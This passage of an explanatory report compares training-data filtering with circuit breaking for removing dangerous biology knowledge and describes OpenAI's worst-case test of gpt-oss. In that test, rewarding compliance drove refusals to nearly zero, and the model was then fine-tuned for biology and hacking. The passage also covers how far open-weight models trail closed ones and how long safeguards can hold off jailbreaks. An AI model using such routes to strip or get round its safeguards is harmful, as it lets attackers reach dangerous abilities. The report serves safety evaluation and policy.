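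O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they asked about related but harmless biology. Many of the standard questions were too easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46% when chance was 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version of the test that didn't show the model the options together. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge didn't suffer noticeably.

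The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal activity of a model that has already been trained when it processes harmful text. Zhao and colleagues tested circuit breaking under the name representation rerouting.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text | Held | Quickly failed |
| Retraining on the missing biology, up to 10,000 steps | Largely held | Failed much sooner |
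| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Failed | Held |
| Retraining and supplying the passage | Failed | Failed |

Leaving the biology out of the original training made models more than ten times as resistant to retraining on it as any method applied to a finished model had. But the 10,000 steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a well-funded attacker could go on for far longer. The models were also small and not very capable, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

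The failure with supplied passages matters because many models can now search the web. A model with no knowledge of virology can still answer questions about a virology paper it finds. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help. This is partly convincing, but a beginner may not understand the paper, and language models are very good at explaining difficult text.

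The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology by having Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and adding the false versions to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering probably works much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole areas of science, where the knowledge is specialised and a filter can recognise it. It works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Hacking is a hard case because a model that can find and fix a flaw in a program already has most of the knowledge needed to exploit it.

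### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most developers test an open-weight model with its refusals in place. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker could do with the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

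They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on general tests. They then trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, using web browsing and data from experts, and separately at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

Retraining improved the model's biology scores a lot, partly because it stopped refusing. The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four biology tests, lower on the other three, and about the same on a set of outside tests. Retraining made little difference to its hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks and mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. No version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

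OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers then concluded that even the retrained versions fell short of its "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving a beginner meaningful help to create a known biological threat. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. To see whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology text had not been cut this way. The two did about equally well on biology. This does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tested removing nearly every relevant document, because a model can still learn a fact from half as many mentions of it.

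The study is a good example of how to test an open-weight model. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it adversarially before release. The study's main weakness is its comparison with existing models. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass, but the total increase after ten may be large. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and they also expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" level.

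### How long closed models stay ahead

Open-weight models have since improved quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap and reported that it had narrowed since 2025.

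Two later estimates come from the research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Estimate | What it covers | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | General ability and long tasks | 4 to 8 months |
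| AISI, through most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

The estimates use different tests and models, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. The UK institute suggests that the gap may look smaller on general benchmarks because developers who are behind train harder for the best-known tests, or because open-weight models are worse at long tasks. Serious hacking is a long task, so the estimates that show a larger gap are probably more relevant to it.

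### Safeguards as a way to gain time

If an open-weight model will match today's best closed model within a year, safeguards on the closed model can't permanently keep its abilities from attackers. The UK institute argues that the safeguards can still delay wide access. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and some won't protect it well. Until that happens, defenders can use the ability to prepare, in a period the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

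The most time that safeguards can gain is roughly

the shorter of (time until attackers have a lasting jailbreak) and (time until an open-weight model catches up)

Suppose an open-weight model will match a closed model's capabilities in six months. If the closed model's safeguards hold until then, defenders get six months to prepare. If attackers find a jailbreak after two months and the developer can't fix it, defenders get only two. Safeguards strong enough to last five years would still give defenders only six months.

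An open-weight developer can gain a little time by delaying release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners had access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their best models for hacking. After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change them. An outside user had already made the altered version that Hugging Face removed in early October.

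The security writer Tom Uren doubts that restricting closed models achieves much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) cites a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions.

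"Moot" is too strong if defenders use the delay. In six months, a software company with early access to a strong model could find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find later with an open-weight model. But customers still have to install the fixes, and a hospital that updates its systems once a year may gain nothing. The delay is also a reason to avoid overcautious classifiers, because defenders can't use it well if the hosted model refuses to help them look for flaws.

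A few months help much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines, better outbreak detection and tighter checks on laboratory suppliers can take years. Safeguards on closed models would have to hold for much longer, and open-weight models would have to stay behind for just as long or lack the dangerous knowledge. Filtering training data therefore matters more in biology than in cybersecurity, but it protects the public only if nearly every developer of a capable open-weight model does it.
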